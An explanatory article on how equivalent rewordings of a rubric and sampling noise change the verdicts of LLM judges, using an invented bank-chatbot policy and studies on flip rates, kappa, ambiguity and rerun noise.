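# How the wording of a rubric changes the verdicts of LLM judges, and how running several wordings exposes unstable ones

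## What an LLM judge does with a rubric

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text. It receives a case, such as a chatbot's reply or a log of a software agent's actions, and a rubric, the written criteria the case has to meet. It returns a verdict, such as safe or unsafe, met or not met, or a score from 1 to 5. A rubric that states what is allowed and what is forbidden is usually called a policy. Researchers and companies run judges on far more cases than they could pay people to read, and use the verdicts to calculate benchmark scores and train other models.

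Any rubric can be worded in many ways that all set the same requirements. The choice of wording doesn't affect the verdict in most cases, but in some it does, and the verdict then depends partly on an arbitrary choice of phrasing.

### From case to verdict

A judge's prompt consists of four pieces of text: the case, the rubric, a question about the case, and an instruction about the form of the answer. The judge's interpretation of the policy depends on the rubric's exact words and their order, because the setup has no separately stored rule to check the case against.

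Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, describe such a setup for grading AI agents, which are language models that act on a user's behalf by running tools and code. Their policy lists six grounds for calling an agent's behaviour unsafe, among them helping with illegal activity, sharing user data beyond what the user authorised, and taking a consequential action that the user did not verify. The judge reads this policy and the agent's trajectory (the record of its inputs and actions), and the prompt asks for a small machine-readable record with a verdict and a short rationale. A program picks out the verdict, and tries again up to twice if it finds none. In their notation

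$$v = J(\pi, \tau)$$

where $J$ is the judge, $\pi$ the policy, $\tau$ the trajectory and $v$ the verdict. The formula looks trivial, but it puts the policy among the inputs. If $\tau$ stays fixed and $v$ changes, the cause is either $\pi$ or the judge's own randomness, since the same prompt sent twice does not always bring back the same verdict.

LLM judges took over much of this work because human grading is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where GPT-4 and 58 expert labellers compared chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Counting ties lowers these figures to 66% and 63%. The researchers acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety, but expected similar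 methods to work there with a modified default prompt.

### Where a verdict on a written policy counts

Many people have since modified the prompt. Weng and colleagues name three agent-safety benchmarks (ASSEBench, R-Judge and ST-WebAgentBench) that use judges' verdicts as a proxy for whether an agent complied with a policy. Model rankings and deployment decisions are then based on those verdicts. They object that none of the three benchmarks includes a check of whether rewording the policy would change the verdicts.

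LLM judges also grade the safety of generated text, a task close to content moderation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on this task and found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. That experiment varied the wording of the text being judged, not the rubric. Sensitivity to the rubric's wording is arguably more awkward, because the rubric is supposed to be the fixed standard.

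The third use is training. In reinforcement learning a model produces responses, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *RubricArmor* (2026) the score comes from a rubric of $m$ criteria. An LLM returns 1 for each criterion $c_i$ that a response $y$ to a query $x$ satisfies and 0 for each that it fails, and the reward is the share satisfied:

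$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(x,y,c_i)$$

With seven criteria, one changed verdict moves the reward by a seventh. A training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each. The judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, and the number of validation responses with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. A check with fresh responses and a different judge also showed a gain but was inconclusive, so some of the original gain may be specific to the first judge.

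*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists ambiguity and semantic stability among the properties of a rubric's language that affect this kind of training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes worse judging and worse rewards to rubrics that overlap, leave gaps or combine separate qualities. A person reading a benchmark report can disregard one odd verdict, but a training run has no such reader and pushes the model toward whatever the judge rewarded.

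### One policy in three framings

In this invented example, a bank wants to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice. Its policy has one prohibition and one exception, and the bank writes the judge's instructions in three ways.

| Framing | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Plain prohibition | "The assistant must not suggest an investment to a user. General information about investing is exempt. Does the reply break this policy?" |
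| Exception first | "General information about investing is exempt from this policy. Otherwise, the assistant must not suggest an investment to a user. Does the reply break this policy?" |
| Permission question | "The assistant must not suggest an investment to a user. General information about investing is exempt. Is this reply permitted?" |

A user says she is 34 and has $10,000 in savings, and asks what to do with it. Here are three possible replies and the verdicts a judge might return.

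| Reply | Plain prohibition | Exception first | Permission question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put all of it into bank shares before Friday." | violation | violation | violation |
| "An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, so its value follows the whole list." | no violation | no violation | no violation |
| "Many people your age put money they won't need for years into a low-cost index fund." | violation | no violation | no violation |

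The bank-shares reply is a clear violation, and the explanation of index funds is clearly permitted. The reply about people her age is borderline because it reads both as a general fact about savers and as a hint about what this saver should do.

A *framing* is one way of wording the rubric and the question. The first table has three framings. A *flip* is a change of verdict on the same case between two framings, or between two runs of one framing. Of the three replies, only the borderline one flips, between the plain prohibition and the exception-first framing.

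An *equivalent rewrite* is a new wording that leaves the requirements unchanged. Moving the exception to the front is one, because the same replies are still exempt for the same reason. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of judges' sensitivity to wording, uses pairs of prompts that are even plainer examples. In one pair, the first prompt reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." The second asks whether the statement is accurate and requests the same two answers.

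The permission question leaves the policy text alone but reverses the answers, so "yes" now means what "no" meant before, and a program has to translate the answers before comparing them. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which one template had the answers the wrong way round, which inflated the disagreement they measured for every judge. Even with the correct translation, one could argue that asking about permission nudges a doubtful case toward one side, so the case for treating this wording as equivalent is weaker than it is for the exception-first framing.

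A *threshold shift* is a rewording that deliberately makes the rubric stricter or more lenient. A strict version of the bank's policy might say that the assistant must never mention any investment to a user who asks about her own money. A lenient one might say that it should avoid pressing a user to buy a specific product. The strict version forbids even the explanation of index funds, while the lenient version allows the borderline reply. Verdicts ought to change here, and a judge whose verdicts did not change would be ignoring the policy. Weng and colleagues built such a pair for the sharing of user data. Under their strict wording, sharing is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe when there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or when sharing does significant harm.

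So a flip is no defect in itself. It counts against the judge when the two framings require the same thing.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two sets of verdicts match, is almost useless for comparing them when nearly every case gets the same verdict. Suppose two graders read the same 200 replies, and each marks 195 "safe" and 5 "unsafe", but they never flag the same reply. Their raw agreement is 95%, even though they disagree on every reply that either of them flagged.

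| | Second grader: safe | Second grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: safe** | 190 | 5 |
| **First grader: unsafe** | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 190 replies out of 200, which is 95%. They also disagree about every single reply that either of them thought unsafe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement to expect if each grader handed out the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random:

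$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Here each grader says "safe" 97.5% of the time, so two random graders with those habits would both say "safe" on 0.975 × 0.975 of the cases and both say "unsafe" on 0.025 × 0.025. Together that makes $p_e$ = 0.9513, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9500 - 0.9513}{1 - 0.9513} \approx -0.03$$

Suppose each grader had called half the replies unsafe and they had still disagreed on ten. Raw agreement would again be 95%, but chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa would be 0.90.

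Some real judges fall near the bad end of this range. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) had judges mark the failures of a deliberately weak model, so nearly every verdict was "fail". Two of the judges agreed 87% of the time with a kappa of −0.05. The study is small, and its percentages fit 30 cases rather than the 45 it states. The gap between agreement and kappa is smaller when verdicts are less lopsided. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), one pair of judges agreed on 95.3% of outcomes with a kappa of 0.58, and another on 90.7% with a kappa of 0.40.

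The prompt itself can produce high agreement among judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when the prompt included the ground truth and on 92.6% when it did not. The paper attributes the higher figure to the prompt narrowing the spread of verdicts rather than to real consensus.

Kappa is also unreliable when one label dominates. It can drop sharply even if the graders agree on the hard cases, a paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Khandelwal therefore treats a kappa near zero as a sign of skewed verdicts, and advises reporting disagreement by type of case alongside it. This seems right. In the table above, ten flagged replies are too few to establish much about either grader, and the four counts are more informative than any single number computed from them.

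The same table works for one judge under two framings. Let the rows be its verdicts under the plain prohibition and the columns its verdicts under the exception-first framing. The flip rate is then one minus the raw agreement, or 5%. That sounds tolerable until one looks at the flagged replies: everything the judge caught under one wording got through under the other. Weng and colleagues write the connection as

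$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{flip}}}{1 - p_e}$$

so a given flip rate costs more kappa the more one-sided the verdicts are.

### A judge can be stable and wrong

These comparisons measure stability, which is whether the judge returns the same verdict when the wording changes. They don't use the correct answer, so they can't measure accuracy. Suppose the bank's judge mistakes any sentence about shares for general information. It passes "Put all of it into bank shares before Friday" under all three framings, so its flip rate on that reply is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately designed their score to work this way. It is the share of items on which a judge gives the same answer under both wordings, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer to every item under both gets a perfect 1.0.

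Sending the identical prompt again does not test accuracy either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on choosing between two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, but they had the strongest position bias of the group, meaning the order of the answers swayed their choice. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, can also persist under every wording.

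In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 kept its choice between two answers when their order was swapped. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of comparisons in which it did from 65.0% to 77.5%. They did not make the examples their default, partly because of the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy."

Accuracy can also hide instability. A judge could be right on 90 out of 100 cases under both the plain prohibition and the exception-first framing, but get a different ten wrong each time. Its accuracy would be unchanged even though 20 of its verdicts had flipped. Anyone who validates a judge by its average agreement with human labels will miss these flips.

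Flips are an attractive signal because counting them takes no human labels, which are often missing in practice. If the policy settles a case and two equivalent framings produce opposite verdicts, we can tell that one is wrong even without knowing the right answer, but matching verdicts may both be wrong. On a reply like the one about people her age, where sensible compliance officers might disagree, a flip may not indicate an error.

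## Why borderline cases are the ones a new wording can tip

The bank's judge returned "violation" for "Put all of it into bank shares before Friday" under every framing, but its verdict on the reply about people her age changed when the exception moved to the front. A simplified model of a judge, with invented numbers, illustrates why, though a real judge need not contain any such numbers.

### A margin, a shift and some noise

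Let the judge's lean on a case be

$$\text{lean} = m + w + e$$

where $m$ is the *margin* of the case (how strongly its content pulls the judge toward "violation"), $w$ is the shift that a particular wording causes, and $e$ is random noise that differs from run to run. The verdict is "violation" when the sum is above zero and "no violation" otherwise.

This example leaves out the noise for now and takes the plain prohibition as the baseline, with $w = 0$. Suppose the exception-first framing lowers the lean by 0.5, and a third framing, which repeats the prohibition after the exception, raises it by 0.5. All three require the same thing.

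| Reply | Margin $m$ | Exception first ($w = -0.5$) | Plain prohibition ($w = 0$) | Prohibition repeated ($w = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put all of it into bank shares before Friday." | 2.0 | 1.5, violation | 2.0, violation | 2.5, violation |
| "Many people your age put money they won't need for years into a low-cost index fund." | 0.3 | −0.2, no violation | 0.3, violation | 0.8, violation |
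| "An index fund can suit savers who have ten years to wait." | −0.2 | −0.7, no violation | −0.2, no violation | 0.3, violation |

Each wording moves all three replies by the same amount. The bank-shares reply is so far above zero that a shift of 0.5 can't bring it down, while the two index-fund replies sit close enough to zero to cross it. In general, if one framing has the shift $w_1$ and another has a larger shift $w_2$, their verdicts differ exactly when

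$$-w_2 < m \le -w_1$$

With shifts of −0.5 and 0.5, that means margins between −0.5 and 0.5. The flip rate therefore depends on both the cases and the judge. A judge will flip hardly any verdicts on a test set full of flagrant violations, but the same judge with the same wordings could look very unstable on a set of hints.

Noise also flips verdicts on borderline cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when ten scores per response were sampled at temperature 0.7 (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), they differed from the most frequent score at least one time in five. To add noise to the bank example, let $e$ follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two runs of the plain prohibition then disagree about the reply on people her age 40% of the time, while one run of the plain prohibition and one of the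 exception-first framing disagree 57% of the time. For the bank-shares reply, the two framings disagree about once in 700 tries. So most of the flips on a borderline reply might have happened without any rewording, and a raw flip rate would count them all as effects of the wording.

### What the model leaves out

The table assumes that a wording shifts every case equally, which is surely false. Putting the exception first ought to matter most for replies that someone could describe as general information, and hardly at all for the rest. The shift can also be large on a case that looks clear. If putting the exception first led the judge to treat any mention of shares as general information, it might lower the lean of the bank-shares reply by 2.5, from 2.0 to −0.5. The verdict would then flip because the wording had an unusually large effect, even though the case was clear. So a flip is evidence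 of a small margin but doesn't prove one.

The margin is also relative to a baseline wording. The verdict depends only on the sum of $m$ and $w$, so adding 0.2 to every margin and subtracting 0.2 from every shift would change no verdicts. A case is near-threshold only for a given judge under some reference wording, and a different judge may have a large margin on it.

A single number is a crude summary when a policy has several grounds for a violation. A reply could be far from a violation on one ground and very close on another. Rewording the clause for the second ground could then change the verdict, while rewording the other clauses would have no effect.

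### Near-threshold for the judge, ambiguous for people

People use "borderline" for two different things. In a *near-threshold case*, the judge leans only slightly toward one verdict. In an *ambiguous case*, informed people disagree or accept more than one verdict as reasonable. The reply about people her age is probably both, which makes the two easy to confuse.

A case can be borderline for an LLM judge even when people would agree on the verdict. A long explanation of index funds might end by telling the user to move her $10,000 into one this week. Every compliance officer at the bank would call that a violation. A judge might only barely favor that verdict, because nearly all of the text is exempt, and a small change of wording could tip it. The flip would then expose a clear error, which a better judge would fix.

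The chatbot might also tell her that most people should keep six months' expenses in cash before anything else. Officers could disagree about whether cash is an investment, yet the judge might return "no violation" every time, under every framing. Its verdicts would then give no sign that the case was ambiguous. A better judge couldn't settle the question, because someone at the bank has to decide what the policy covers. In their experiment on rewritten policies, Weng and colleagues tested how often flips and ambiguity coincide.

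### Where ambiguity comes from

Vague terms are the most familiar source of borderline cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes a word with several meanings from a word with one meaning and a fuzzy boundary. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a definition can specify which. "Tall" has a single meaning, but a definition helps much less because there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. The bank's word "suggest" also has a fuzzy boundary, so some hints will be borderline however carefully the bank defines it.

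Missing facts have a similar effect even when the words are precise. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives the example of an instruction that lacks the context needed to infer a speaker's intent. If the bank's judge receives only the reply "I'd go with the second one", its input doesn't show whether the user asked about two funds or two branch addresses.

Clauses can also conflict. Suppose the bank adds a rule that the assistant must answer every question about the bank's own products, and a user asks which of its two funds she should buy. The new rule requires an answer that the other clause forbids, so the judge has to decide which one takes priority without instructions.

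Finally, a rubric may not cover the case. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, consider a student who has an AI quiz her on the course material under the classroom rule "students cannot use AI for their homework". The rule neither prohibits nor explicitly permits this, so a reader may hesitate to give either answer.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

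Most rating tasks don't let raters record that hesitation, because they ask for one label per item. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where the criteria have several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one rating correct. They compare *forced choice*, where a rater picks a single option, with *response set* elicitation, where a rater marks every option they find reasonable, which can include both "yes" and "no".

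An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out what forced choice does to the data. For an item $i$, it writes

$$O_i = F_i\,(E_i\,\theta_i^*)$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ contains the share of raters who would, on careful reflection, endorse each set of options. The matrix $E_i$ adds errors from inattention. The matrix $F_i$ describes how a rater picks one option from the set they have in mind, and $O_i$ is the distribution of single answers that the researcher sees.

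Suppose, leaving slips aside, that 30% of raters think only "violation" is reasonable, 30% think only "no violation" is, and 40% would accept both. If nine in ten of those who accept both choose "violation" when they must pick one, "violation" is the majority label with 66% (30% plus 36%). If only one in ten of them do, its share falls to 34% and the majority label becomes "no violation", even though nobody's considered view of the item has changed.

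Forcing a choice on ambiguous items can make a good judge score poorly. The judge might recognise exactly the items on which both answers are reasonable, but when it has to choose, pick the opposite answer from the majority of human raters. A cruder judge that sees only one defensible answer will score well if it happens to favour the same answers as the raters. In experiments on 11 rating tasks with 8 commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges with forced-choice ratings could, in the worst case, select one that performed 30% worse than the judge selected with response sets. A high agreement score on ambiguous items may therefore partly measure whether the judge and the raters break ties the same way.

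An easy substitute for their response option is to add "maybe" to a yes/no question. This gives the same information, provided raters are told to choose "maybe" whenever both answers are reasonable.

### Measuring how ambiguous a policy is

Response sets reveal ambiguity within one rater's mind. Dong and colleagues measure it across a whole group, by giving raters a policy and a list of concrete cases and scoring how much they disagree. They ask each rater whether the policy permits the case, and separately whether it prohibits the case. The two answers combine into one number $x$, which is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits", and 0.5 for a rater who says that it does neither or both. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on the case is

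$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x})$$

and the policy's ambiguity score is the average of $d$ over the cases. If 20 of 30 raters say "permits" and 10 say "prohibits", $\bar{x}$ is 0.67 and $d$ is 0.89. If all 30 say that the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case, as they might for the student with the quiz, $\bar{x}$ is 0.5 and $d$ reaches its maximum of 1. The formula splits exactly into a part for indecision within raters and a part for conflict between them. In the 20-to-10 split all of the score comes from conflict, and in the quiz example all of it comes from indecision.

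Recruiting 30 people for every draft of a policy is expensive, so the researchers also simulate the raters. One language model invents stakeholders with opposing views, and another writes out each stakeholder's concerns and then answers in character. To check the simulation, the researchers wrote 20 alternative university policies on free speech and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. They then had 30 US adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judge the cases under each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means the same ordering of policies and 0 means no relation.

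That is a moderate result from one subject area, but it was still better than asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly. Those direct ratings were only weakly related to the human scores. On another set of 20 policies, which the researchers designed to sound clear when they were contentious and unclear when they were not, direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the opposite order from the case-based scores. Because the set was designed to mislead direct ratings, it is little evidence of how often they fail on ordinary policies. But testing a policy on cases rather than judging its prose seems sound, because people can still apply a decisively worded rule in different ways.

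Rules for AI systems have the same problem. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) in which different executors applying the same "constitution", a list of plain-language principles, agreed on only 73% of verdicts.

### Where people split and judges don't

Simulated raters are language models too, and they may miss a reading that some people hold. Thailand's bar examination provides an unusually clear example. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges grade the same 15 essay answers. Each grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

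The regulation bases the grade on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. An answer with a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. The regulation has no rule for an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decides the question. Three of the 15 answers were of this kind. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

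Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 averaged 5 or more on those three answers, in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three averaged between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 5.5, but its scores across all 15 answers tracked the strict examiner's only weakly. In the justifications required of every judge, at least three (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) identified the missing section for all three answers but put it in a milder category.

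Three answers and one dissenting examiner are thin evidence, but the other 12 answers suggest that the examiner isn't just harsh. The examiner averaged 5.5 on them, a little below the colleagues' 6.1 and 6.3. The examiners also agreed with one another on those 12 answers almost as much as the three LLM judges did. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but handles any number of raters, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLM judges. With the three disputed answers included, it was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the LLM judges.

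So these answers are ambiguous for people, but most of the judges lean the same way on them. If the pass mark on this question were 5, most of the judges would on average pass the disputed answers, and one of three qualified examiners would fail them all. The study used a single prompt, so it didn't test whether a rewording would have changed the judges' verdicts. It does show that agreement among models is poor evidence that a rubric is clear. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with the examiners' average tends to rule out judges that share the minority's reading.

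Safety grading shows a related pattern, but there the disagreement is between judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess a chatbot's responses to two groups of requests. One group asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other concerned violence, crime and similar overt harms. The researchers also translated every response from English into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. Some of the results on whether the response was safe are below, with raw agreement first and alpha second.

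| Comparison | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges with each other, in English | 74%, −0.04 | 92%, 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself, across six languages | 87%, 0.46 | 95%, 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with itself, across six languages | 98%, 0.51 | 97%, 0.79 |

Label imbalance can't easily explain the gap in agreement between judges. Alpha, like kappa, drops when one label dominates, but raw agreement is also much lower for advice. This is largely because the judges interpreted "safe" differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all, while the other judges passed most of it.

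The evidence about a single judge's consistency is weaker. Measured by alpha, every judge for which it could be calculated was less consistent on advice. Measured by raw agreement, four of the six were more consistent, because they called nearly all the advice safe in every language. The comparison is also complicated because the chatbot mostly refused the violent requests or answered with stock disclaimers, which are easy to grade, and because the judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of the changes are noise. The experiment also varied the responses and kept the rubric the same.

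In the margin model, financial advice may be ambiguous mainly because judges have different thresholds. A judge that passes nearly everything and one that fails nearly everything can disagree on a case even when both have large margins on it. Rewording the rubric might then flip few of either judge's verdicts.

### The value choice inside a forced verdict

Gur-Arieh and colleagues identify a problem beyond inconsistency, which they call *ambiguity collapse*. When a term has several legitimate readings and a model returns a single verdict, they argue, the model has made a value choice that the verdict hides. One of their examples is a rubric OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", whose meanings political traditions dispute. A judge has to adopt one tradition's reading to give a score, but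 the score looks like a neutral application of the rubric.

The bank's judge makes a smaller choice of the same sort. Calling the reply about people her age a violation puts protecting customers from a bad nudge ahead of giving them useful information, and passing it does the reverse. The word "violation" in a log file doesn't show that ranking, and a reader will assume that the verdict followed directly from the policy.

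Making judges more consistent doesn't answer this objection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that convergence could even be worse, because it would give the impression that only one reading exists. In the Thai study, for example, someone who saw only the 26 models' scores would have little reason to suspect that a qualified examiner had read the regulation so differently.

In practice, many systems have to decide unclear cases. The bank's chatbot either sends the reply or holds it back, and a training run needs a number for its reward. Human institutions settle unclear cases too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models must often pick one reading to be useful, but add that human institutions usually leave a traceable decision that somebody can appeal. The strongest part of the objection is therefore the missing record, which a system can supply while still giving verdicts. They mention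 a content-moderation pipeline, described by Dave Willner, that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it back to the policy's writers when the verdicts conflict. The pipeline can catch an ambiguous case only if the judge's verdict changes with the wording. A judge that applies the same reading of "investment" under every paraphrase would pass the advice about cash without alerting anyone.

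## Separating the effect of wording from the judge's own noise

*Rerun noise* is the rate at which a judge's verdicts flip when it gets the identical prompt again. A pipeline that compares paraphrases can mistake this noise for an effect of wording, and the policy's writers may then look for an unclear phrase that didn't cause the flip.

### Where the noise comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

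$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The setting $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the bank's judge is choosing between two verdicts, "violation" with a score of 2.0 and "no violation" with a score of 1.5. It writes "violation" 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

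In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

Even greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt on a commercial server, because the token scores can differ slightly between runs. The server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because the computer rounds after every addition. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, since each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

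A difference that small matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But a judge that writes out its reasoning may make hundreds of such choices before the verdict, and one different word can change the rest of the argument. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) lists batching among the causes of variation at temperature zero, along with mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model passes each token to a few of its many sub-networks.

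How much a judge's verdicts vary when the same prompt is rerun depends on who runs the model and how. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) re-sent identical requests with the same seed, the number that fixes the random draws. All 34 calls reproduced exactly on a setup that the researchers controlled, but none of the four comparable pairs from an outside host did. Four pairs is a small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open-weight judges repeated 100 comparisons without changing any verdicts. The same judges changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so a judge with no rerun noise can still be unstable.

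Verdicts can also drift over time. In one case from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), run at temperature zero, nine of ten attempts gave the same verdict, but three more attempts six days later all gave the opposite one. Reruns within an hour would have missed this change, and anyone who tested two wordings a week apart could easily have attributed it to the wording.

Some newer models don't accept a temperature of zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the setting on every call in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), several OpenAI models each graded 23 students' homework five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of zero, gave 15 students the same total every time. GPT-5, which had a minimum temperature of 1, did so for only 3, and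 one student's total varied by 5 points. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

### How often verdicts change without any rewording

Evaluators can easily leave a judge's sampling randomness on by accident. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation harness (a program that runs test cases and collects the verdicts) from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code called the judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the pass/fail boundary disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

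Tamba tried five sampling configurations in 690 calls to models from two providers. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict even under greedy decoding, where the judge can choose only the most likely token at each step. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge is reproducible. We can't infer from this how often ordinary items flip, because all seven items were borderline.

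Other studies found much less noise. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) had four judges answer yes/no questions about generated text, such as whether a performance review had a constructive tone. Their verdicts agreed across reruns more than 99% of the time, although the reasons they gave varied far more. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, 2026) tested nine frontier models on cases chosen to be uncertain. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, averaged over three tests: repeating the prompt, adding a random string to it, and swapping the order of two arguments.

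Fifty repeats per question give a more detailed picture. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. If $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the three possible outcomes over $N$ runs, the flip rate is

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

or the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6%, but the noise was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight questions exceeded 20% for each judge. One reached 56%, which is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie. At temperature zero the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

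This measure understates how often two runs disagree. If 14% of runs depart from the majority on a question with two outcomes, two runs picked at random differ 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. The measure also includes the effect of answer order as well as randomness, because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between runs. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict because of the shuffling alone, and the paper reports such a bias for GPT-4o mini.

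Taking a majority vote over reruns reduces the judge's noise, but it can take many runs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took 11 runs on average. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 runs weren't enough.

Voting over reruns shows the judge's usual verdict under one wording, but a different wording may produce a different majority. Yagubyan tried a second template on ten questions, with 20 runs per template, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Yagubyan estimates that a 20-run majority differs from the 50-run verdict about 3% of the time, so noise alone might explain one or two of the five changes. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

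### Subtracting reruns from rewordings

The standard correction is to measure flips under rewording, measure flips on reruns, and subtract. The result is the *excess flip rate*. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when the wording changes and 9% when nothing does, the excess is 3 percentage points. Weng and colleagues apply the same correction to rewritten safety policies. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues write it in terms of agreement:

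$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

$\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items that get the same verdict under two wordings, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share that get the same verdict in two runs of an identical prompt. If $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is negative, rewording lowers agreement more than rerunning does.

The benchmark's 880 items come from four collections that people had already labelled. A judge evaluates each item four times, twice with template A and twice with a reworded template B. For coherence, one template begins "Rate the coherence of this text", and another uses the question "How coherent is the following text?" Comparing the two runs of each template gives the agreement on reruns, and comparing A with B gives the agreement across wordings. When the judge chooses between two candidates,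 each item appears in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first candidate is right exactly half the time.

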